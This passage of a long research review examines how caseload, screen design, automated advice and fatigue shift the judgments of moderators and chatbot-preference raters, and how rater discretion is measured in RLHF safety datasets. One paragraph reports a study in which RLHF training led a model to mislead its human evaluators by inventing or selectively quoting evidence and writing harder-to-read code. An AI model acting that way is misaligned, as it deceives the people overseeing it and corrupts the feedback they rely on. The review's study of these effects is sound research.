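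Half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians that differed from the court's average by more than 50 percent. If the average were 40 percent, these judges would have granted fewer than 20 percent of claims or more than 60 percent. Chance partly explains the gap between the two most extreme judges in any large group, but it is unlikely to explain why so many were this far from the average. The judge's gender and previous work experience were both related to a claimant's chance of winning.

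Appeals might correct much of this. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) tracked the final outcomes of applications for US disability benefits. In most state offices, a computer assigned each new claim to the next available examiner. The researchers calculated how often each examiner approved claims, then tested how well that rate predicted whether an applicant ended up with benefits, including after an appeal. For about 23 percent of applicants, the final outcome depended on which examiner first handled their claim. Young people, people with low past earnings and people with mental impairments were overrepresented in this group.

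Offices sometimes departed from the rotation by sending urgent claims to examiners who specialized in them. A researcher who overlooked this could wrongly attribute the effects of an unusual set of claims to the examiner.

Recent studies use the same method for outcomes other than approval. Ziegler, in *How Do Caseworkers Affect Job Search Outcomes?*, studied Austrian employment offices that assign caseworkers by the jobseeker's month of birth. A caseworker one standard deviation better than average added six days of employment in the first year, a fairly small effect. Vethaak, de Bruijn and colleagues (2025), in *Deter and Deteriorate*, studied welfare applicants whose randomly assigned caseworkers differed in how long they took. Longer processing deterred applicants, an effect that an audit of approvals and refusals could miss.

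Officials' decisions can differ for reasons other than caseload. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, an analysis by a research group at Syracuse University, found growing disparities between immigration judges but no definitive link to pressure for faster decisions. However, it noted that disparities had grown in other administrative courts whose managers were pushing to reduce a backlog.

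The method also cannot detect drift that all officials share. If every patent examiner's grant rate rises by 10 points, the differences between examiners stay the same. Detecting it takes a comparison like Frakes and Wasserman's, which follows the same examiners as their review time changes.

### The parole judges and their lunch

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) is the most famous study in this area and one of the most disputed. It analyzed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, with a snack break and a lunch break. The share of favorable rulings fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65 percent after the break. The researchers speculated that repeated decisions wore the judges down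 and made them more likely to leave prisoners where they were.

This reading holds only if the order of cases was close to random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that it was not. Prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session and were less likely to win. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for whether prisoners had lawyers.

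Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, argued that scheduling could explain much of the decline in favorable rulings before lunch. Favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavorable ones 5.2. A judge who can roughly guess which cases will be long may leave a long one until after lunch. Only 12 percent of the favorable cases would fit into the last five minutes, compared with 46 percent of the unfavorable ones. The last cases before lunch would then be mostly refusals even if the judge decided every case on its merits. Glöckner simulated such a judge and got a decline about as steep as the observed one. When he assumed that the judge could not guess a case's length, a much smaller decline of roughly 15 percent remained, largely because Danziger and colleagues had left out the last 5 percent of cases in each session.

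Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, studied the same parole system again using newly collected data on 804 rulings, without excluding the cases at the end of each session. The chance of parole fell from about 60 percent to around 30 percent as a session went on. Officials said the prison service had set the order of cases at random. The decline didn't depend on whether prisoners had lawyers, and the researchers found little evidence for Glöckner's suggestion that judges were managing the length of their sessions.

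A real effect about half the size of the original is therefore plausible. Two of the four authors also worked on the 2011 study, so a replication by an independent team would be more convincing. It is also unclear whether tiredness, hunger or mood causes the decline. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study that links fatigue to poor lending decisions by bank credit officers, has a cleaner design in one respect, because the bank's software assigned the cases and set their order.

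The size of the effect matters for arguments about replacing people with software. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, showed that writers on AI in law often cite the 2011 study of hungry judges to make automated decisions look better. He argued that the study was too doubtful for this purpose. The newer data make the basic pattern more credible but don't support the picture of a judge who refuses almost everyone before lunch.

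### The cheapest decision

Patent examiners with less time approved applications more often, while parole judges were more likely to deny parole late in a session. Both patterns make sense if people under pressure tend to choose whichever decision is easiest for them.

US law presumes that a patent application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time without finding a good reason to reject it is supposed to grant it. The examiner needs almost no justification to grant an application but has to make an argument to reject one, and the applicant will probably answer it, which creates more work later. For the parole judges, by contrast, refusing took less work. Their written decisions averaged 47 words for refusals and 90 for favorable rulings.

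The Israeli civil courts may fit this pattern too. A plaintiff normally has to prove the claim, so a judge without time to work through the evidence may find it easier to rule for the defendant. This is only a guess, but it would explain why plaintiffs did better when caseloads fell.

Agreeing with a computer can also be the quickest choice. *Routinized Deference (2025)*, a working paper on child protection in the United States, compares agencies before and after they adopted software that predicts risk. The number of investigations did not rise, but caseworkers confirmed abuse or neglect in a substantially smaller share of cases. The paper attributes this to workers short of time defaulting to the software's recommendation. This is plausible, but the share could also have fallen because the kinds of cases that reached investigators changed.

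Content moderation queues within one company can have opposite defaults. One queue might contain public posts that users have reported. Keeping a post takes one click, while removing it means choosing the rule it broke and writing to the user. In another queue, software might have already hidden the posts and filled in the rule each one broke. Confirming a removal then takes one click, while restoring a post requires a written reason.

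Suppose each queue holds 100 posts, of which 30 break the rules. The moderator has time to read 60 properly and takes the one-click option for the other 40. If the unread posts break the rules at the same rate as the rest, 12 of them are violations and 28 are harmless.

| | Time to read every post | Hurried, keeping is cheaper | Hurried, removing is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 30 | 18 | 58 |
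| Violations left up | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Harmless posts removed | 0 | 0 | 28 |

The same moderator, with the same opinions, is too lenient in one queue and far too strict in the other. If the company combined the queues, it would see 76 removals where the written policy calls for 60, and might conclude that its moderators were a little strict everywhere. It therefore has to measure the direction of drift separately for each queue.

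The default depends on blame as well as effort, so counting clicks will not always reveal it. For escalation staff, dismissing an alert probably takes less work than preparing a police referral. But after a case like Tumbler Ridge, a reviewer may fear being blamed for a wrong dismissal more than they mind the extra paperwork. Reviewers could then drift toward referral instead, even if the written policy stayed the same.

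### Applying this to AI reviewers

None of these studies measured moderators, raters or escalation staff, and the size of the effects probably doesn't carry over. A patent examiner spends 19 hours on an average application, while a FanBase moderator had just under five minutes per report, so we can't infer from the patent results what cutting those five minutes to four would do. Parole hearings are closer in length to a moderator's review, but those studies measured a case's place in a session, not the total caseload.

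The research methods transfer better. Moderation software already distributes cases and records decisions, so a company could compare moderators much as Maestas and colleagues compared examiners. It would have to allow for queues that rank posts by severity and for hard cases that go to senior staff, because a moderator who handles the worst posts will remove more posts without being any stricter. A company could also give randomly chosen moderators fewer cases for a month, whereas researchers in public agencies had to wait for caseloads to vary by chance.

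Escalation staff are harder to compare because each may see few serious cases, so even large differences between them could be due to chance. Raters are easier to compare because several can label the same pair of replies, which removes differences between cases without random assignment.

Raters comparing two chatbot replies have no obvious low-effort option equivalent to granting a patent or refusing parole. The easiest choice might be the reply on the left, or the longer one because it looks thorough at a glance. The theory predicts that hurried raters will use some shortcut but not which one, and a shortcut based on length would affect a reward model very differently from one based on position.

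Appeals removed only some of the differences between disability examiners, and no one can appeal a wrongly dismissed alert. If pressure makes escalation staff more likely to dismiss alerts, the company may learn of a mistake only after someone has been hurt.

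## Experiments on how raters and reviewers judge

Experimenters can change one condition themselves instead of waiting for it to vary by chance. They can give two groups of people the same posts or chatbot replies and vary only the question, the wording of the reply or the advice on the screen. Companies control most of these conditions too, and may not realize that changing them affects how strictly reviewers enforce a rule.

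### Asking about the facts or about the rule

Suppose an apartment building bans large dogs, and a company wants to train software to enforce the ban. The company could show raters photographs and ask whether each dog breaks the rule, or it could ask only whether each dog is large and then apply the rule itself. Logically, the two methods should give the same result.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people asked whether an item breaks a rule judge differently from people asked only which of the banned features it has. The researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers used 2,000 images or short texts, and two groups of 20 people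 labeled each item. One group saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. The other saw only the three features and said which were present, and the researchers counted a violation if a person ticked any of them.

The people who saw only the features produced more violation labels under all four codes. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. With 20 raters, a gap of 15 to 20 points means three or four more raters count the item as a violation, enough to reverse a majority vote on a borderline case. For meals, the two groups differed significantly on 37.8 percent of items, and on about 63 percent of the contentious ones. For comments, they differed on only 3.5 percent.

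Part of this gap could be arithmetic, since a person with three boxes to tick has three chances to produce a violation. But people who saw the rule were also less likely to report the features themselves, for 11 of the 12 features. Missing context doesn't explain the gap either. The researchers told another group what the features were for, for example that the clothes should be suitable for an office or school, and this group's answers still differed from those of people who judged the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, without having tested it directly, that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because wrongly accusing a dog's owner could do harm in a way that wrongly calling the dog large would not.

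The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the judgments of people who had seen the rule. Classifiers trained on the feature labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. The loss was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data. For comments, where the results were noisier, switching to a larger model improved accuracy by about 2 percent, while keeping the small model and asking people about the rule improved it by 5.5 percent.

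This complicates Coyne's advice to split a rater's task into narrower questions. These participants mostly used their discretion to be lenient, so a company that removes that discretion may enforce a harsher policy than people would apply if they saw the rule. Whether that counts as drift depends on what the rule's writers wanted. The codes were fictional and no one could lose a pet, so the size of the gap may differ in real moderation.

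Screen layout can change how many violations people find. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 paid participants to five layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets, using the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
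| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest hate speech labels and the fewest offensive language labels. Someone who has ticked "hate speech" on that screen can move on without considering whether the tweet is also offensive, which may explain part of the difference. Classifiers trained on the single-screen labels were the worst at predicting offensive language across the combined test labels. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

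Automated reviewers may also be sensitive to how the task is designed. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) gave seven language models the same tweets under 12 defensible versions of the task and found that the models' judgments varied with the design.

### Confident wording and repeated claims

The style of chatbot replies can mislead the raters who compare them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied this with crowdworkers, people who take small paid tasks online. One group gave replies an overall score, and another marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors, which take more effort to check, lowered it much less.

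The researchers then added hidden instructions that made the models write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors when the reply sounded confident. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates, and found fewer factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, probably because the cautious replies were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers thought the cautious replies contained more errors. The researchers acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased judges, but these crowdworkers would have rewarded confidence partly at the expense of accuracy if they had been labeling preferences.

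That experiment used models from 2023, which were far weaker than today's. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of training a model to win human approval. They recruited 35 people experienced in careful reading, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge a model's answers to questions about a long passage. These evaluators accepted 41 percent of the model's wrong answers before its training and 65 percent afterwards, although the model was hardly any better at the task. With a more general reward model, the share rose from 47 to 70 percent. The error rate of ten students who judged computer programs also rose after the training, from 31 to 46 percent.

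Tone was only part of the problem, since the trained model also invented evidence or quoted it selectively and wrote programs that were harder to read. Neither experience nor a bonus for correct verdicts protected the evaluators. However, they had only three minutes per question, too little for most people to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). No group worked without a time limit, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from haste. The models were also small, so these percentages probably don't apply to current ones.

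Expert raters might be less swayed by confident wording. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers gave supportive messages higher average ratings than trained experts did on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. This suggests that experts apply stricter standards within their field, but the study didn't test confident wording, and an expert on empathy could still miss a confident mistake about tax law. Stronger models also make fewer obvious errors, so the ones left for raters to catch are subtler. The effect of confident wording may therefore persist, although its current size is uncertain.

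Changing how material is presented does not always make reviewers less accurate. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) softened the hateful text shown to reviewers to protect their mental health. Accuracy did not fall, and reviewers caught a slightly larger share of the hate speech.

Seeing a headline before can make even professional moderators more likely to judge it true. For *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (2024), Lin, Savio and colleagues worked with TaskUs, a company that moderates content for technology firms. During their workday, 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. After another task, they judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5 percent of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3 percent of the new ones.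 The increase was similar for true and false headlines.

In a second experiment with 239 moderators, some rated headlines for accuracy from the start instead of for interest. For them, having seen a false headline before no longer made it more believable. The effect of repetition was small, but it followed a single earlier viewing, and a moderator may see the same false claim many times. But a moderator whose job is to check facts may already be thinking about accuracy, which would give them some protection.

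### When the machine gives advice

A reviewer often sees a classifier's verdict before reaching a decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject advice more accurate than their own judgment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reviews evidence that time pressure may increase automation bias and that having to answer to others for a decision reduces it.

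Researchers ran three experiments in the Netherlands to distinguish always deferring to software from following it only when its verdict fits a stereotype. In the first, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Those who believed the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert, so the experiment found no automation bias.

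The second experiment gave the same null result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. The third experiment tested civil servants and found neither pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers thought the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible but hard to confirm without a similar test from before the scandal.

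These null results show only that people did not trust an algorithm more than an expert. People might still trust both too much, and measuring that requires a group that gets no advice.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 participants labelled quotes from community conversations by theme, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. In the main experiment, when raters saw no suggestions, a majority of the five on each quote chose only 40 percent of the labels the model would have suggested. When raters saw the suggestions, this rose to between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference, which fits the Dutch finding that the advice matters more than its source.

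The suggestions did not save time, but they made raters more confident and increased agreement. Without suggestions, the five raters unanimously chose 8 percent of the model's labels, compared with 38 percent when the screen highlighted those labels in advance. A manager who used agreement to check quality would have seen a large improvement, even though much of the added agreement came from raters copying the same suggestions.

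The effect also distorted the model's measured performance. Schroeder and colleagues scored the model with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses correct labels or adds wrong ones. The model scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. If a company produced its gold-standard items from labels of the second kind, it could end up testing reviewers on how well they agree with the model. The themes were open to interpretation, so following a suggestion was not always a mistake, but the human check was much less independent than it appeared.

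Errors are easier to identify when the task has a correct answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong ones. A moderator might similarly confirm an automatic removal to avoid writing a reason for restoring the post.

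Participants' attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted performance better than age or other demographic traits, and skeptics caught more errors. A company could therefore change how often its reviewers overrule the software by hiring different people, without changing the rules or the software. This qualifies Lipsky's view that working conditions matter more than who does the job.

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) tested 25 experienced Snapchat moderators on 2,400 posts and found that they decided faster when given structured explanations of why a post might break the rules. Speed alone doesn't show whether the explanations helped the moderators think or led them to stop thinking for themselves.

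### Time limits, pay and fatigue

Experiments that vary the time available come closest to testing the effect of caseload. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 30 people to see each photograph of a dog for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds. Participants then had unlimited time to choose among ten breeds. Longer viewing improved performance, but with diminishing returns. Combining several people's answers preserved the quality of the labels despite the limits and helped to identify the photographs that needed more time. Participants preferred the shorter limits.

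This is encouraging for simple image labelling, but the groups were tiny, and recognizing a dog at a glance is a poor proxy for reading a conversation or comparing two long replies. Combining answers also works best when people make different mistakes, so a majority vote won't correct the error if hurried raters all favor the longer reply.

A uniform time limit would probably harm difficult cases most. In *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (2025), people judged which of two invented posts was more likely to break a moderation policy, and took longer when the choice was harder. A 20-second limit wouldn't affect a post that takes five seconds to judge, but it would remove two-thirds of the time from one that takes a minute. Average accuracy might then change little while decisions on the hardest posts became much worse.

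Paying for accuracy does not reliably help. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a performance bonus and found no consistent effect. They report that some earlier studies found performance pay increased engagement, while others found no effect. Higher fixed pay did not consistently improve labels either. These findings don't show how payment per item affects workers like the freelancers in Sofia, because a piece rate rewards speed, whereas these bonuses rewarded correct answers.

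The evidence on fatigue is weaker still. In Kern and colleagues' experiment, some participants labelled all their tweets for one category and then again for the other, and they found fewer violations in whichever category came second. They labelled 59.0 percent of tweets as offensive language when that category came first and 54.4 percent when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5 and 31.8 percent. The researchers suggest that tiredness may have lowered the quality of the second round. But the first reading could also have changed participants' standards, so the effect of fatigue is hard to separate from that of question order.

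*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh, while agreement fell. The paper treats long runs as a sign that people were labelling on autopilot.

The texts themselves could produce the same pattern. If labels come in random order and label *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of them, the average run length is 1 / (1 − Σ*pᵢ*²). With three equally common labels, the average is 1.5. If one label rises to 60 percent and the others fall to 20 percent each, the average rises to about 1.8, even if the raters are fully alert. An experiment that showed the same texts early to some people and late to others would distinguish between the two explanations.

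### From an hour's work to months of it

Most of these participants worked for less than an hour. Beck's participants reviewed ten figures each, Kern's labelled up to 50 tweets, and Schroeder's spent an average of 35 minutes on about 20 quotes. By contrast, a researcher who interviewed moderators in India found that they routinely received around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift (University of Queensland, 2025). That leaves about 19 seconds per item, so 50 tweets would take them roughly 16 minutes. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* similarly reports that many decisions take 10 to 30 seconds.

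Some experiments also recruit participants who are not professional moderators. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* simulated moderation with American crowdworkers, only 6 percent of whom had done such work before, and could not reproduce moderators' strict time constraints. Lin and colleagues and the Snapchat experiment tested professionals, but still on a special task. Moderators who know that researchers are timing them may behave differently than they do in their normal work.

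The biases could grow or shrink as reviewers spend longer in the job. A moderator might learn after a few weeks that the classifier is often wrong about a certain dialect and stop trusting it there. Patent examiners became gradually stricter the longer they stayed in the same grade, so experience can offset some of the effect of having less time. But a moderator could also learn that supervisors rarely question a confirmed removal, and confirm more of them. Participants who check ten figures in an experiment have no supervisor to learn this from.

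Short experiments also can't measure who stays in the job. If the moderators most troubled by careless decisions quit first, as Lipsky's theory suggests, the team's decisions could drift further from the written policy even if no individual changed. Random assignment at the start of a study would not prevent this, because the people still working after six months would no longer be a random group, so researchers would also have to follow those who left.

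## Measuring raters' discretion in preference data

Some developers have published the preference labels from their own projects. These datasets hold tens of thousands of decisions that raters made during real work, so they complement hour-long experiments. The labels don't show why raters chose as they did. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) tries to infer the reasons by comparing raters' choices with a list of principles.

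The method starts from a debate about judges. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general rules leave some cases unsettled, and that judges have to use discretion to decide them. Ronald Dworkin objected that principles still constrain a judge when no rule settles a case. In Dworkin's view, a rule either applies or doesn't, but a principle has a weight, and judges have to balance conflicting principles. Hart also held that similar cases should be treated alike. Applied to raters, these ideas suggest asking how much weight raters give each principle and how consistently they apply it.

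### When principles agree, conflict or are silent

For a given pair of replies, the principles on a list can stand in one of three relations:

- They agree if at least one principle favors a reply and none favors the other.
- They conflict if at least two principles favor different replies.
- They are silent if no principle favors either reply.

When the principles all favor the same answer, they determine the choice, so the rater has no legitimate discretion. When they conflict, the rater has to decide which principle matters more. When no principle favors either answer, the rater can choose freely, but nothing on the list explains the choice.

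In one comparison from the data, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. One reply invites the user to consider how belief in God might be good for the friend, and the other asks how the user wants to persuade the friend. The first reply is better at balancing both sides and avoiding harm, while the second is more helpful and obedient. By choosing the first, the rater put balance and caution ahead of helpfulness.

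### Three measures, with an invented example

Call the two replies A and B. Let *pᵢ* be 1 if principle *i* favors B, −1 if it favors A and 0 if it favors neither. Let *r* be 1 if the rater chooses B and −1 if the rater chooses A. Then *r* × *pᵢ* is 1 when the rater sides with the principle and −1 when the rater goes against it.

Discretion arbitrariness is the share of agreed cases in which the rater goes against the principles:

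Arbitrariness = Pr(*r* × *pᵢ* = −1 for some *i*, given that the principles agree)

Principle supremacy is how often one principle wins when it conflicts with another:

Supremacy of 1 over 2 = Pr(*r* × *p₁* = 1, given that *p₁* × *p₂* = −1)

Suppose a rater makes ten comparisons, and the list has three principles. A dash means that a principle favors neither reply.

| Comparison | Be helpful | Avoid harm | Avoid professional advice | Rater's choice | Principles |
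|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | – | A | Agree |
| 2 | A | – | – | B | Agree |
| 3 | – | B | B | B | Agree |
| 4 | B | B | – | B | Agree |
| 5 | A | B | – | B | Conflict |
| 6 | B | A | A | A | Conflict |
| 7 | A | B | – | A | Conflict |
| 8 | A | B | B | B | Conflict |
| 9 | – | – | – | A | Silent |
| 10 | – | – | – | B | Silent |

The principles agree in the first four comparisons, and the rater goes against them once, in comparison 2, so arbitrariness is 25 percent. Helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm in comparisons 5 to 8, and the rater sides with avoiding harm in three of them, so the supremacy of avoiding harm over helpfulness is 75 percent. The rater sides with avoiding professional advice both times it conflicts with helpfulness, so its supremacy over helpfulness is 100 percent, based on two cases.

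Buyl and colleagues use the supremacies to rank the principles, much as chess federations use results to calculate Elo ratings. They give each principle a weight *w*, chosen so that 1 / (1 + e^−(*w₁* − *w₂*)) is as close as possible to the supremacy of principle 1 over principle 2. A supremacy of 75 percent corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between the weights. A principle that always wins ranks first, so this rater's ranking is avoiding professional advice, then avoiding harm, then helpfulness.

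The third measure, discretion discrepancy, compares two such rankings. If there are no ties, it is the share of pairs of principles that the two annotators put in opposite order:

Discrepancy = *D* / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Here *n* is the number of principles and *D* is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. If a second rater put avoiding harm first and avoiding professional advice second, one of the three pairs would be reversed, and the discrepancy would be 33 percent. The discrepancy is 0 percent for identical rankings, 100 percent for fully reversed ones, and about 50 percent on average for unrelated ones.

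### What the labels showed

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to two publicly available safety datasets. The harmlessness part of a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022 had 2,354 test comparisons, and PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, had 16,422. Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so the researchers used 21 from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered public views on how a chatbot should behave. These include "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "respect non-Western views".

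For each comparison and each principle, the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to judge which reply better followed the principle, and they allowed it to answer "neither." They presented the replies in both orders and discarded answers that depended on which reply came first (0.7 percent in Anthropic's data and 3 percent in Peking's).

The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of comparisons. In the rest, they agreed or favored neither response. Each principle on its own favored neither response more than half the time. When the principles agreed, Anthropic's raters still went against them in 28.9 percent of cases. Peking's raters did so in 14.4 percent of cases when they gave one overall preference, 14.0 percent when they judged safety and 20.0 percent when they judged helpfulness.

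When principles conflicted, Anthropic's raters most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked low, though no principle always won. Buyl and colleagues object that a fundamental right like free expression shouldn't rank below operational guidelines like helpfulness. But the free speech principle on their list tells the chatbot not to censor even potentially harmful content. These raters' job was to identify harmful replies, so one would expect that principle to rank low if they did their job.

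The researchers also trained reward models on the raters' labels, then used the reward models to train language models. The table shows arbitrariness and discrepancy from the raters' ranking as percentages, with Anthropic's data first and Peking's second.

| Annotator | Arbitrariness | Discrepancy from raters |
|---|---|---|
| Raters, overall preference | 28.9 / 14.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 21.8 / 13.6 | 14.3 / 15.9 |
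| Reward model based on Mistral-7B | 22.9 / 13.1 | 20.5 / 16.1 |
| Llama-3 8B before training | 66.1 / 48.2 | 69.0 / 51.3 |
| Llama-3 8B after training | 67.3 / 50.3 | 71.2 / 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B before training | 8.0 / 58.7 | 39.1 / 42.3 |
| Mistral-7B after training | 9.1 / 60.1 | 43.9 / 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 / 6.9 | 36.6 / 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 / 7.7 | 52.8 / 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 / 0.9 | 35.1 / 25.1 |

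The reward models ranked the principles much as the raters did, but the language models trained with them did not. Training didn't bring either language model closer to the raters. All four discrepancies rose slightly, by less than the margin of error.

This result is weak evidence that raters' priorities fail to reach the chatbot's users. The researchers measured a language model's priorities by asking it to choose between two finished replies, but the training adjusts what the model writes. A model could learn to write more cautious answers without getting better at comparing answers written by others. The two language models were also small, and one did worse than chance on Anthropic's data, which suggests that it was a poor judge in general.

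The rankings are also less precise than they appear in the tables. At most about 470 of the 2,354 comparisons from Anthropic contained a conflict, while the 21 principles form 210 possible pairs. One comparison can contain conflicts between several principles, but some pairs still have few cases or none. The standard errors of the discrepancies in Anthropic's data are about 4 to 8 points.

### Whether "arbitrary" choices were arbitrary

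The raters had never seen the 21 principles, so an arbitrariness of 28.9 percent does not necessarily mean they were careless. For carelessness alone to explain that figure, about 58 percent of the labels in these cases would have to be guesses, assuming that raters who read properly always followed the agreed principles and the rest picked at random.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic collected its data. Workers chatted with a model, tried to get harmful replies from it, and at each step picked the more harmful of two replies by their own idea of harm. A worker who thought a preachy reply did more damage than a blunt one was therefore following the instructions, even if a list written later might imply otherwise. Arbitrariness in this dataset can't be drift from the written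 policy, because that policy let workers decide what counted as harmful.

Peking's raters did have a written policy, but it differed from the 21 principles. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the guidelines for judging helpfulness. In one example, a user wants to steal corporate secrets and both replies explain how. Under the guidelines, raters should prefer the first because it uses fewer words. A rater who applies this faithfully may pick the more dangerous of two replies. If GPT-4o rates them equally helpful, the label counts as arbitrary. This probably helps explain why arbitrariness was higher for the helpfulness labels than for the safety labels.

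The choice of principles also affects the number of conflicts. One of the 21 principles requires the chatbot to put the common good above individual preferences, and another requires it to put individual liberty above collective welfare. Nobody could follow both, so some of the conflicts come from the list and not from the replies.

Using GPT-4o as the judge is a further problem. It went against the agreed principles in less than 1 percent of cases, but it had also decided what the principles favored, so the figure shows only that its judgments were consistent with each other. Some of those judgments are debatable. When a user asked whether people were still trying to convict Donald Trump of inciting a riot, one reply called the question too broad and the other answered it. GPT-4o credited the evasive reply with avoiding professional advice, which the user hadn't asked for. Buyl and colleagues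 acknowledge that judging even a single principle can require discretion.

Another model might have given different verdicts. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models check 5,000 responses against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent as problematic, while OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent. Any two judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of responses, and most disagreements came from different readings of the rules rather than oversights. Model judges may also be too decisive. In a test of judging evidence, *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found cases where a model quoted material both for and against a claim, then returned a one-sided verdict even though the instructions allowed it to report a conflict. If GPT-4o did something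 similar, it would have classed some silent cases as agreed, and raters who chose freely in those cases would look arbitrary.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. In that study, 468 people rated 900 chatbot responses, and o3's scores matched the average human score better (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement) than a typical person's scores matched the average of the others (0.32). A good model can therefore approximate a crowd's average rating better than one crowdworker can, but this doesn't make the model an authority on what a principle means.

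Raters went against GPT-4o's reading of the principles in 28.9 percent of comparisons, which is no more often than they disagreed with Anthropic's own researchers during the company's project (about 37 percent). The comparisons in Anthropic's project were probably harder, however, because they were not limited to cases where the principles agree. The most defensible conclusion is that raters and GPT-4o often differed. The labels alone can't show who was right, and they can't show whether raters rushed, because none of the three measures uses the time a rater spent.

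Some raters may have worked hastily. About 80 percent of Anthropic's data came from workers on Mechanical Turk, a task platform. Bai and colleagues note that these workers produced data much faster than those on Upwork, where hourly pay was easier to arrange. They also mention that roughly 20 people produced about 80 percent of the data while the company was choosing which workers to keep, so much of what appears in the measures as human priorities may be the habits of a small group.

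### Later audits

Both datasets and the models that Buyl and colleagues tested are old, but researchers still use the data. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a November 2026 study of flattery in chatbots, took 18,064 examples from Anthropic's dataset.

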